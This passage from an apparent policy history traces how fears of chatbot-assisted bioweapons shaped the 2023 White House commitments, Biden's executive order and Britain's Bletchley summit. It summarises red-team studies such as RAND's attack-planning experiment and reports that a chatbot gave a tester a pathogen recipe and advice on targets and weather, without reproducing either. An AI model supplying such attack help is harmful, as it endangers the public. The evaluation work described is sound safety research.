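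He recommended that governments require companies to test their models for dangerous biological capabilities before release, which was close to what Amodei proposed to the Senate in July. He also wrote that biological risks were a concrete case of wider AI risks and "could catalyse general AI governance measures". Amodei similarly described imminent risks to the senators as practice for later ones. The adviser and Amodei made the same case within weeks of each other, as one would expect if they belonged to one epistemic community.

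However, the companies may have influenced the advisers. Sandbrink cited OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 as an example of pre-release testing, and noted that people at leading AI companies had already pointed to dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy funded his doctoral research, but his paper appeared too late to explain why OpenAI or Anthropic began looking at biology.

#### RAND's planning study

RAND's study of attack planning was the most rigorous part of this research. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) assigned twelve teams of three people to play attackers. The teams worked on four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet and two others also had a chatbot, each using a different model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.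 Gryphon helped design the study and supplied 18 of the 45 participants, and AI companies provided access to the models.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the average score for biological feasibility, *B*, with the average for operational feasibility, *O*, to give a viability score, *V*:

*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises a plan that is good in one respect and poor in the other. For example, one team with a chatbot scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was 2.37. In the same scenario, the team with only the internet scored 4.25 and 3.00, for a viability of 3.57.

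In December 2023, before RAND published its final results, Casagrande told Schumer's AI forum about a preliminary finding that groups with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", with no significant difference on the scientific side. He warned that few teams had taken part. RAND's interim report had been more cautious. It left the operational effect to future research, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*.

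The final results in January 2024 were less alarming than Casagrande's. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 for viability, and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). The operational scores were 3.38 with a chatbot and 3.06 without. Even the 0.88-point operational lead of teams with the more helpful chatbot was not significant (*p* = 0.14). Casagrande may have seen scores from before the experts met to discuss and revise them, but neither he nor Mouton and colleagues explained the discrepancy.

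None of the plans in RAND's study was a good enough basis for an effective attack. However, the study could not have detected a difference in viability of less than about one point, and RAND did not test models without safeguards. Because the study examined only planning, Walsh (2024) objected to RAND's public statement that language models did not increase the risk of an attack.

RAND had just received millions from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity when it published a finding that undercut a popular warning. This counts against the simplest version of the funding argument, that donors pay for alarming research and get it. Mouton and colleagues attributed the study's funding to gifts and RAND's own income, without naming donors. They also thanked Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risks. Funders and directors can help set priorities by influencing which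 questions researchers study, even if they don't decide the findings.

RAND's later publications expressed more concern about the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that attackers need practical skills that a model cannot teach. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine ways to reduce the risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Much more capable models were available by then, so the change need not reflect any donor's wishes.

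### Disagreement among biosecurity experts

People at organizations with the same funder did not all hold the same view. Michael Montague worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had received Open Philanthropy's $10 million grant that spring. He told Semafor in November 2023 that nobody could predict how a newly designed pathogen would behave in a human population. Scientists could not predict this reliably even for new strains of COVID-19, which they had studied intensively. His argument is strongest against the fear that AI will design new pathogens, since an attacker who used a known one would face less of this uncertainty.

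Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected more broadly that each stage of making a biological weapon required different specialists, including people who knew the particular pathogen. She also said that forecasts about new technology tended to ignore the difficulties its users faced. Sandbrink had cited her 2014 book on weapons programmes as evidence. Both accepted that a lack of practical skill had limited past programmes, but Sandbrink thought AI might eventually reduce the need for such skill.

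Disagreements among experts in biological weapons are a problem for the common-source account. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared beliefs about causes, and these experts disagreed about whether a lack of information was the main obstacle to an attack. A Semafor reporter noticed that AI researchers who warned of biological weapons rarely mentioned the sceptics' arguments. If an epistemic community did influence both companies and governments, it was probably a smaller group that already worried about AI and catastrophic risk, rather than biosecurity experts as a whole.

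Anthropic approached Gryphon, so at least one company was looking for experts on biological misuse before any such expert had publicly tested its chatbot. A company or White House office that is already worried about misuse will tend to consult people who take the worry seriously, and their advice may strengthen a priority that already existed.

Gryphon's expertise is also hard to credit to the new network. Casagrande described staff with decades of experience in biosecurity, and in 2015 the firm had drafted an analysis of gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Gryphon brought this older expertise to Anthropic, so Anthropic and the government both drew on the field of biodefence. But the field's existence doesn't explain why people began to apply it to chatbots in 2022 and 2023.

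### Whether a former official counts as government

The answer depends partly on how one classifies Matheny. His testimony and his comments on OpenAI's system card support the view that governments led if he counts as an official, or that companies and governments drew on a common source if he counts as an adviser. Someone who emphasises Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND might instead see him as part of a privately funded campaign.

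Classifying his work by the position he held at the time is more accurate. He was an official until June 2022, so any role he had in the White House's early interest in drug-design software counts as the government's. When he testified in March 2023 and commented on OpenAI's drafts, he was an adviser, with no power to require anything of the company. From September 2023 he also had a formal tie to Anthropic, which matters in judging RAND's help with the executive order that autumn.

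Shared advisers and funders seem to explain how the concern spread during 2023 better than how it began at OpenAI and Anthropic. Advisers such as Matheny and Sandbrink gave officials arguments and proposals that matched what the companies were saying, but the evidence does not show that they were involved when either company began its work on biology. Matheny is the best candidate for a common source, but his influence is hard to separate from the government's because he had worked in government for years and left only two months before OpenAI began looking for testers.

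## How biosecurity entered the White House commitments and the 2023 executive order

Regardless of who first interested OpenAI and Anthropic in biology, the White House put the subject into federal AI policy, first in the July 2023 commitments and again in the executive order of 30 October. The commitments mostly repeated what two companies were already doing. The order is harder to classify as company-led or government-led, because much of its biological content came from outside the AI industry.

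Officials amplified the priority if they took it up from someone else, and originated it if they set it themselves or devised a measure that nobody had suggested to them. They could also do some of each. If a company warned the White House that chatbots could give out dangerous information about viruses, and the White House then wrote a rule that no company had requested, it would have amplified the company's concern and originated the rule.

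Several kinds of evidence can help show whether officials borrowed a measure or devised it themselves. An earlier public proposal shows that officials were not the first to think of the measure, but not that they had read the proposal. Shared wording suggests borrowing if the words are unusual, but specialists in weapons control use many of the same phrases. A draft that an outsider sent to the White House would be better evidence than either. Participants' accounts are also useful, but some participants want credit and others want to avoid blame.

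### A box of test tubes

The best-known contact between the White House and a chatbot tester is a briefing by Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific red-teamed Claude for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, he brought a small black box holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) places the meeting in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, and adds that the chatbot had suggested targets and suitable weather for an attack.

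The briefing's date matters because it could not have influenced the commitments if it came after they were announced on 21 July. Hersman and Nelson give only the year, 2023. The notes to Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* put it in April. Casagrande did not mention the briefing in his statement to Senator Schumer's forum that December, so the month depends on Bloomberg. But April is plausible, because Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February, and the findings Casagrande gave Schumer included advice on targets and weather, which Hersman and Nelson also connect with the briefing.

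If the date is right, White House officials heard about findings like Gryphon's well before Anthropic published its study in July. According to the podcast notes, the briefing alarmed the officials and woke them up to the danger. That is probably an exaggeration for the White House as a whole, since some of its staff had been in touch with a drug-design company about the misuse of AI since March 2022. The National Security Council also had a unit dedicated to health security, which has since closed, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Officials may not have realized until April that an ordinary chatbot could help, because they had mostly associated the danger with design tools.

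It is less clear whether Casagrande counts as a messenger for the companies or as an independent expert. Gryphon had worked on biosecurity long before it worked on chatbots, and officials could have invited him for that reason. But he learned what chatbots could do by working with AI developers, beginning with Anthropic. Even if no company sent him, his briefing probably brought a concern from the companies' testing to the White House.

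### Other contacts before July

At about the same time, President Biden met privately with his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to discuss AI. According to AIP's *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, he drew attention before the meeting to the "AI Bill of Rights", a White House plan for protecting civil rights and democratic values. The advisers may have raised biology in the meeting, but Biden did not mention it in public.

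In May the White House hosted the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, Biden told them that companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe and secure before deployment. He was therefore asking for testing before release at least two months before the companies promised it. Neither WilmerHale nor Ee and O'Brien, who also mention the meeting, report any discussion of biological weapons, though two of the four companies had examined the subject by then and could have raised it.

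Anthropic had other opportunities. Four days after the July announcement, Amodei told the Senate that his company had already briefed officials. At least some of those briefings probably took place before the announcement.

The White House also heard from AI companies and their critics through Barack Obama. He and Biden talked about AI over lunch in June, and Obama contacted campaigners, academics and leaders of AI companies to inform the administration's approach, according to officials and an Obama aide quoted by Good Morning America. Because the White House was hearing these views through several people at once, it is difficult to credit any one conversation with the result.

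### The pledge to test for biological risks

In the first of eight commitments, the companies agreed to red-team their models for "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, lists five subjects that the companies promised to give significant attention:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop, design, acquire or use
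- hacking
- the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems
- models that can copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias

OpenAI had discussed all five in its GPT-4 system card four months earlier. The card also covered other subjects, including false answers and effects on the economy, and did not rank them. The White House list was shorter and began with weapons. The commitments drew largely on what a company had already tested, but gave biology more prominence than OpenAI had.

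Anthropic is the most likely source of that prominence. It had spent the previous six months on biology and said it had advocated the commitments, though it had an interest in taking credit. But its position on testing is well documented. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, tabulates what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said publicly about regulating AI. All three companies supported red-teaming before release, and Anthropic thought the law should require it. The search took nine hours and ended after the July announcement, so the table is better evidence of what the companies wanted than of who wanted it first.

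Officials could also have put biology at the top themselves. The White House had published a biodefence strategy nine months before the announcement, and any security official would think of germs and chemicals when asked how a new technology might kill many people. The wording does not show where the idea came from, because a phrase about lowering "barriers to entry" for weapons could have come from the system card, the biodefence strategy or a specialist who had seen neither.

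The pledge nevertheless covered only the companies' own kind of product, generative models, and only those more powerful than any yet released. It listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models used for comparison. In comments that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published three days after the announcement, Tim Fist said the commitments did not seem to cover narrower systems. He thought it would be nearly impossible to get such promises from the makers of narrow systems, because so many more organisations could build them. The 2021 commission, Representative Eshoo and Jason Matheny had worried about biological design tools, which are narrow systems of this kind. If officials with that older concern had written the pledge from scratch, it would probably have mentioned design tools.

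In the biological part of the pledge, the White House seems to have amplified an existing concern. Its contribution was to get competitors to accept that part, including Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which had published little about biological risk. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Washington AI Network (2024) that 15 American companies had made the commitments by June 2024.

### The reporting duty

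The executive order went beyond promises by directing the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report how they were producing and protecting them, along with the results of their red-teaming. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described these rules to a Senate subcommittee nine days after Biden signed the order, in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (Inglesby, 2023). He called the order the strongest action on AI that any government had taken.

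The reporting duty drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, which Matheny had proposed using for the same purpose six months earlier, in April 2023. His proposal was much the same, except that he wanted the Defense Department to collect the reports. Wei and colleagues report that Anthropic also supported a registry for AI developers, with registration before large training runs, and note that this might need new legislation. Matheny's proposal is the closest of these to what the White House did, and the use of the same law makes it less likely that the similarity is a coincidence.

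The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs during training. This was a different kind of threshold from the one Matheny had suggested, which was 100 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb connects the two:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. That is well above Matheny's threshold but only about 1/300 of the order's.

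The change made a large practical difference, because Matheny's version would have covered a model that was already three years old, while the order, like the July commitments, was aimed at models more powerful than those on the market. This benefited companies whose existing products fell below the threshold, but it doesn't prove that they asked for it. Officials who wanted to move quickly also had reason to avoid a dispute about models that millions of people were already using.

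The two White House texts also have similar wording. In July the companies promised to look for ways models lowered barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". Inglesby described the order's concern as AI lowering the barrier to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use biological weapons". The drafters of the order seem to have started from the commitments and added synthesis. If so, they carried the concern from a text that reflected company practice into one that could compel companies to report.

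### A lower threshold for biological models

The order set a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genomes of viruses. Developers had to report these models if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold and about a third of what GPT-3 had needed. Biological design tools are usually far smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

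This provision is the most likely to have originated with officials. Neither Matheny's April proposal nor the company positions that Wei and colleagues collected contained anything like it. OpenAI and Anthropic sold general-purpose chatbots and published tests of them, while the provision matched an older worry among officials about software that designs molecules and pathogens.

The reasoning behind the number was already in circulation, however. Sandbrink had published his distinction between the risks of chatbots and those of design tools in June 2023. Soon after the order came out, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Semafor that an AI tool adapted to biology might be riskier than a general chatbot, although he agreed that the physical work would remain very difficult. A White House drafter could have turned this distinction into a number without outside help,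 or an adviser could have supplied it. The second possibility deserves particular attention because people at RAND helped with the order.

### What RAND contributed

A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told people that RAND had helped to draft it, according to Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to him, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. Cruz also cites a December 2023 Politico report that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts. Politico linked their work especially to section 4, which covers safety and security. Cruz also relates a more modest account from RAND's spokesman, who said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

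Jeff Alstott, who had the same title as the scientist, had worked on technology and national security at the White House and earlier managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposed six federal actions, which the table compares with what the order did.

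| Alstott's recommendation | What the executive order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for big training runs | Required owners to report large clusters, and told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Required developers to report how they protected such models |
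| Independent assessors must examine these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report their own red-team results, with no power to hold a model back |
| A "safe harbor" should let companies share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Suppliers of synthetic genes and of synthesis machines must check their customers | Made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen customers |
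| Suppliers must screen orders longer than about 50 base pairs for dangerous sequences | Made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen orders, leaving the details to the White House science office |

The order covered five of the six recommended subjects, mostly in a weaker form, and omitted the safe harbour, although Cruz wrote that it captured all six recommendations. Nover reports in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that a Homeland Security report to Biden in 2024 still recommended safe harbour measures. The order also left out Alstott's boldest idea, a review of AI models before, during and after training, which he had compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

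The closest match is the figure of 10^26 operations, which Alstott gave the senators as a possible threshold. The match is strong evidence that RAND and the White House were working from the same ideas, but weaker evidence of who supplied them. The White House may have copied the figure from Alstott, but if RAND was already exchanging drafts with officials in September, he might have been repeating a number he had first seen in one of theirs.

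Matheny's April proposal makes RAND the more likely source of the reporting duty as a whole. The proposal did not mention biology, but Alstott linked the two. He told the senators that existing models could already help people outside government plan and carry out attacks that would cause a pandemic, and that future models might allow one person to kill millions. His claim was much stronger than Anthropic's, which in July described the effects as probably small but growing. RAND's planning experiment, published four months after Alstott spoke, found no significant advantage for teams with a chatbot.

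Cruz saw RAND's role as part of a campaign by large AI companies to write their own rules, and as a continuation of government censorship of social media. He pointed out that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz was the committee's senior Republican, wrote two months before a presidential election, and called the government's safety standards "woke". His letter also treated section 4 as a plan to control speech, although the section's biological provisions have no evident connection with speech.

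The personal ties are real, but the timing makes them an unlikely source of the reporting proposal. Anthropic announced its trust on the day Alstott testified, five months after Matheny first proposed the reporting duty. His seat on the trust could have given him a reason to keep promoting the idea, but not to come up with it. RAND, which Cruz accused of serving AI companies, also asked for more than the White House was willing to impose on them.

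RAND, a private organisation, proposed the reporting duty and then helped to write it, which weakens the view that officials originated it. But the White House decided which of RAND's suggestions to accept, and the two RAND employees most involved had both previously worked at the White House. Outside influence therefore looks smaller if former officials are counted as part of government than if they are classified by their employer in 2023.

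### Synthesis screening

Much of the order's biological section concerned suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening purchases and customers, including criteria for identifying dangerous genetic sequences. Six months after the framework appeared, agencies would require the life-sciences researchers they funded to use suppliers that followed it.

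The push for DNA synthesis screening did not depend on AI. The Department of Health and Human Services had published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010. Inglesby said that his center, other biosecurity specialists and leaders of the synthesis industry had been calling for a framework to make buyers use suppliers that screened carefully. Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey had proposed legislation on the same subject. The table by Wei and colleagues has no entry for synthesis screening, but they were looking for proposals about AI and might have passed over others.

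A critic of the amplification account can therefore object that officials did far more than repeat the companies' concern. They added screening, a substantial measure from older biosecurity policy that regulated a different industry. The objection is correct about the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether a model could give someone instructions for making a biological weapon, while screening is meant to stop that person from obtaining the materials.

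But the measure was not new to the biosecurity field or the government. Officials took a voluntary practice that experts already wanted to strengthen and tied federal funding to it. This was also amplification, but of biosecurity specialists instead of AI companies. It also fits Kingdon's idea that a solution can exist before a suitable problem appears. Screening would have been just as useful in 2021, but concern about AI led to the 2023 executive order, where supporters of screening could include it.

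However, AI was also a real reason for screening. If models make it easier to design a pathogen or learn how to make one, it becomes more important to stop people at the point where they must buy genetic material. Inglesby made this argument when he described screening as protection at the boundary between digital design and physical harm. He also thought the order did too little because it did not bind buyers without federal funding, and he asked Congress to cover everyone.

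### Studies and tests by federal agencies

The order required the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing what AI models could do in biology, and guardrails to reduce the risks. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-teaming. It also called for a study of the biosecurity risks of new AI tools, according to CSET's *Assessing the AIxBio Policy Landscape*. CSET noted that the first of these biological tasks were due within 180 days, which meant late April 2024.

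The Department of Homeland Security examined CBRN threats more broadly. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office wrote a report for Biden on the danger that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use AI to build CBRN weapons. The government released the report in June 2024. Nover reported that it recommended building agreement among agencies.

The idea of studying the problem has the clearest history inside government. In October 2022, Eshoo had asked two White House offices to deal with AI and biosecurity, and Inglesby cited her letter as an example of official concern. The mid-2023 bills calling for such studies had not passed before the order, but Biden could assign studies without Congress. In doing so, he took up a request that elected officials had made in public.

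These agencies were also already responsible for the subject. Homeland Security had an office for weapons of mass destruction and the Department of Energy runs national laboratories, so neither needed an AI company to explain why pathogens or chemical weapons mattered. The guidance on red-teaming is different because AI companies had developed the practice for their own models. Inglesby expected the institute's work to help make it a common industry standard.

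The order's biological provisions have at least three sources outside the White House. Chatbot testing came from the companies, synthesis screening came from biosecurity experts and earlier federal guidance, and the reporting requirement probably came from RAND. Congress had asked for studies. The lower threshold for biological models is the only provision with no identifiable earlier proposer.

### What officials said about it

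Buchanan has described the administration as interested in AI from the start, and he told Washington AI Network in 2024 that it had been working on the subject before ChatGPT. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said the strongest early technical signal was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Dario Amodei wrote the paper with colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic with him. The paper and GPT-3 persuaded Buchanan and others who were about to join the administration that computing power mattered.

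The order used computing power to decide which models were dangerous enough to report. The idea that more computing produces more capable models reached officials partly from researchers at AI companies, years before anyone briefed them on biology. Buchanan was talking about AI in general, so his account supports the view that officials had their own interest in powerful models before 2023, but it doesn't show when they began to connect chatbots with pathogens.

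AlterNet quoted Buchanan as saying that the Biden administration was "very alert to" the biological risk, and that the order had a long section on it. The same article noted that he now advises Anthropic, which gives him a reason to stress the danger, but less obviously a reason to credit the government with noticing it. Even if he is right, the administration could have been very alert to the risk in October because of what it heard in April.

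Buchanan also told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the government's work with companies began before the order, and gave the July commitments as an example. Fortune (2023) described the order as building on those commitments. Neither account suggests that officials wrote the order without the companies or that the companies dictated it.

Other officials explained why they wanted to go further. Arati Prabhakar, the President's science adviser, said in August 2023 that the market limited what companies could do, however good their intentions. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), she called the commitments "only one part" of the answer and said the government had to meet its own responsibilities. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled that Biden had told his staff they could not move "at a normal government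 pace". Biden thought the government had responded too late to social media. Zients had drawn the same lesson on the day of the July announcement, when he said the administration would ask Congress for more power to hold companies to account.

These reasons would have applied to AI even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. They suggest that the White House had its own motive for making rules in 2023, and that biological weapons were one of the gravest risks for those rules to cover. Officials and Anthropic both wanted compulsory testing, but Anthropic could only ask for it, while the administration had the legal power to require reports from Anthropic and its competitors.

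## The British government and the Bletchley summit

Britain followed much the same pattern as the United States in 2023. Its biosecurity officials had long worried about biological attacks, but their 2023 strategy did not discuss chatbots, and biological weapons were missing from the government's first plans for chatbots. Ministers connected the two subjects in the months before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, after the prime minister met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain has a stronger claim to have led in examining the models, because it set up a body inside government to do so.

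### AI policy in the spring

On 24 April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government presented the taskforce mainly as a way to help the economy and public services. It planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, with the first trials in public services within six months.

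The announcement discusses safety at length, but mostly in the sense of making models reliable enough for businesses and the public to trust. It does not mention biological weapons. Its only reference to national security is in a quote from Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty, welcoming the funding.

A month later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Their joint statement, which the government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from "disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It does not mention biology either. But Anthropic was by then more than halfway through its biology study, so Amodei could well have raised the subject under national security.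 The four men also discussed "voluntary actions that labs are considering", which suggests that the companies had some safety measures in mind before the meeting.

### The Biological Security Strategy

The government published a new biosecurity strategy on 12 June. Three days earlier, in a letter titled *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden (2023), told the chair of a Commons committee that the new strategy updated the 2018 version to reflect changed risks and especially the lessons of COVID-19. The 2018 strategy had already listed a deliberate biological attack among the main dangers. In a wider review of defence and foreign policy in 2021, the government had judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful CBRN attack by 2030. British officials therefore had their own reasons to care about biological weapons well before ChatGPT.

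The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) discusses AI only briefly. It states that AI has "converged" with bioscience, and lists uses such as drug discovery and gene editing. It also states that robotics, machine learning and AI are automating biology and creating "new cyberbiosecurity risk", where computer security and biology overlap. It warns that more people can now do dangerous research cheaply, and that someone could misuse DNA synthesis to build new pathogens. It does not consider whether a chatbot might teach a beginner to do so. The White House's biodefence strategy, published eight months earlier, does not consider this either.

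The strategy devoted a page to its main example of AI, DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold. Three months earlier, Jason Matheny had cited AlphaFold when he warned American senators about new pathogens, but the British government praised its use in research on drugs and antibiotic resistance. It added that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts, in fields including biosecurity and bioethics, before making the model freely available.

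DeepMind took advice from biosecurity experts before it released AlphaFold's code in July 2021, at least a year before OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4. This is an earlier example of a company acting on biological risk than OpenAI's tests. But DeepMind was asking how to release a design tool safely, and the government did not report what the experts advised or whether DeepMind changed anything as a result.

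The government said it might encourage DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and might set requirements for anyone selling or operating benchtop DNA synthesis machines. It was considering synthesis screening more than four months before President Biden signed the executive order, and without referring to chatbots. This supports the view that screening came from older biosecurity policy. The strategy contains no requests to the companies that build general-purpose models.

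### What the summit covered

By September ministers had adopted the companies' term "frontier AI". They told the UK Parliament before the summit that they had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event published that autumn, the UK government chose two kinds of risk for discussion, misuse and the loss of control over advanced systems. Its first example of misuse was a "bad actor" using AI "in biological or cyber-attacks". The April announcement had not mentioned biological weapons.

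The government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It acknowledged that its definition built on those used by "various civil society and corporate actors". This acknowledgement is the clearest statement in the British documents that companies helped shape the summit's subject.

The introduction allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, which could have included biological design tools. But the government excluded AlphaFold and similar systems from *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper it published on 25 October. In June it had written about AlphaFold and DNA synthesis, and by October it was writing mainly about the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. In *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, the law firm Allen & Overy highlighted the paper's warning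 that ChatGPT could produce detailed instructions for developing biological or chemical weapons.

The government presented the paper as a contribution to discussion, not as policy. It said it had focused on evidence for risks, and acknowledged that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated. The paper therefore doesn't show how British officials ranked biological misuse after weighing the evidence on both sides.

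On 1 November the countries at the summit issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It opens with the benefits of AI and credits the "international community" with the work done so far. According to a UK government press release summarising the agreement on risks, the countries expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The word "biotechnology" could cover both chatbots and design tools.

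Participants in the summit's session on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Their examples included designing biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had reached a similar judgement about its own model in July.

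### Who supplied the biosecurity content

The government did not say who put biological attacks on the summit's agenda. Civil servants, outside recruits and the companies all had the opportunity.

Civil servants had the most experience of biosecurity. The Cabinet Office had just coordinated the Biological Security Strategy, and Jonathan Black, one of the two people Sunak chose to prepare the summit, was a former deputy national security adviser. Black or Cabinet Office officials could have added biology to the summit's agenda without help from a company. However, the Cabinet Office's work on the strategy suggests that in June British biosecurity officials did not yet connect biological threats with chatbots.

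The main recruits came from technology. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government agency for ambitious research, had advised on the taskforce since April and was Sunak's other representative for the summit. Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce, and the government described him in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* as a leading figure in British technology. The Biological Security Strategy had already cited a report on AI by Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, though for facts about drug discovery and Britain's AI industry, not about weapons.

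Companies had direct access to the organisers. Clifford and Black began talks with other countries and several leading AI developers in early September, when the summit's content was still under discussion. Donelan also met campaigners and other civil society groups. Any of these people could have raised biological weapons, but the companies had the most detailed findings, since OpenAI and Anthropic had spent months testing models for biological weapons risks.

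The experts who reviewed the October paper were probably not the source of its material on biological weapons. The government named eight, including William Isaac of Google DeepMind, Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in July. They specialised mainly in AI, its social effects or the safety of computer systems rather than biological weapons, and they only commented on the text. The government did not name the officials or advisers who wrote it.

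The strategy's footnotes offer some evidence that British and American officials drew on some of the same specialists. The government cited a 2018 article by Kevin Esvelt, who later ran the classroom exercise with chatbots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for the claim that more people could do dangerous research. It also cited an article on the recreation of the extinct horsepox virus by Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who later testified about Biden's executive order. But both articles appeared years before ChatGPT, and the citations do not show that the government took either man's advice on AI.

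CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival, and CLTR, a think tank that works on catastrophic risk, published a joint response to the strategy. They welcomed the new leadership arrangements and the £1.5 billion a year the government had set aside. They may have influenced the strategy before it came out, but a response published afterwards can't establish that.

### Whether Britain gave the companies a stage

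The order of events suggests that Britain took up a concern the companies already had. In April the government was promoting AI without mentioning biological weapons. It then met the heads of three companies, adopted their term for the most advanced models, and organised a summit where misuse in biology was a main subject. Britain could also have picked up the concern from Washington. The July 2023 commitments had put "bio" and "cyber" together, as the British did in the autumn, and OpenAI and Anthropic had probably influenced that text.

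By either route, Britain amplified a concern about chatbots that others had raised first. Its contribution was still large. The White House had obtained promises from seven American companies, whereas Britain persuaded governments as different as Brazil, France, India and Saudi Arabia to endorse a statement that included biotechnology among the risks.

Britain had worried about biological attacks since at least 2018, and needed no company to tell it that they mattered. But British officials probably did not extend that worry to chatbots by themselves. The strategy was the obvious place to do so. They published it three months after OpenAI described its weapons tests of GPT-4, and still wrote about automation and DNA synthesis instead.

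### Testing and published policies

The second reading, that Britain led by building its own capacity to test models, rests mainly on the taskforce. Sunak announced the taskforce a month before he met the company heads, so that meeting did not prompt it. But its original purpose was to help Britain build and use AI, so its early date is not evidence of early concern about biological misuse.

Within about six months, the taskforce was helping other governments understand the dangers of AI. Its staff gave demonstrations at the summit, and a minister later told the UK Parliament that these and the October paper had informed participants about the main risks. Until then, officials who wanted to know what a chatbot could do had relied largely on developers, their contractors or studies like RAND's. A government with its own testers can independently check what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic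 tell it.

The taskforce still relied on the companies' cooperation. The company heads had agreed in May to work closely with it, but their joint statement did not oblige them to hand over a model or delay a release if officials found a problem. At the summit the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Britain also encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. On 4 September, the UK government (2023) had announced that participants would discuss how to put "risk-mitigation measures" into practice at frontier AI organisations. The White House had asked companies to sign one shared text, but Britain asked each company to describe its own policies, which made the policies easier for outsiders to compare.

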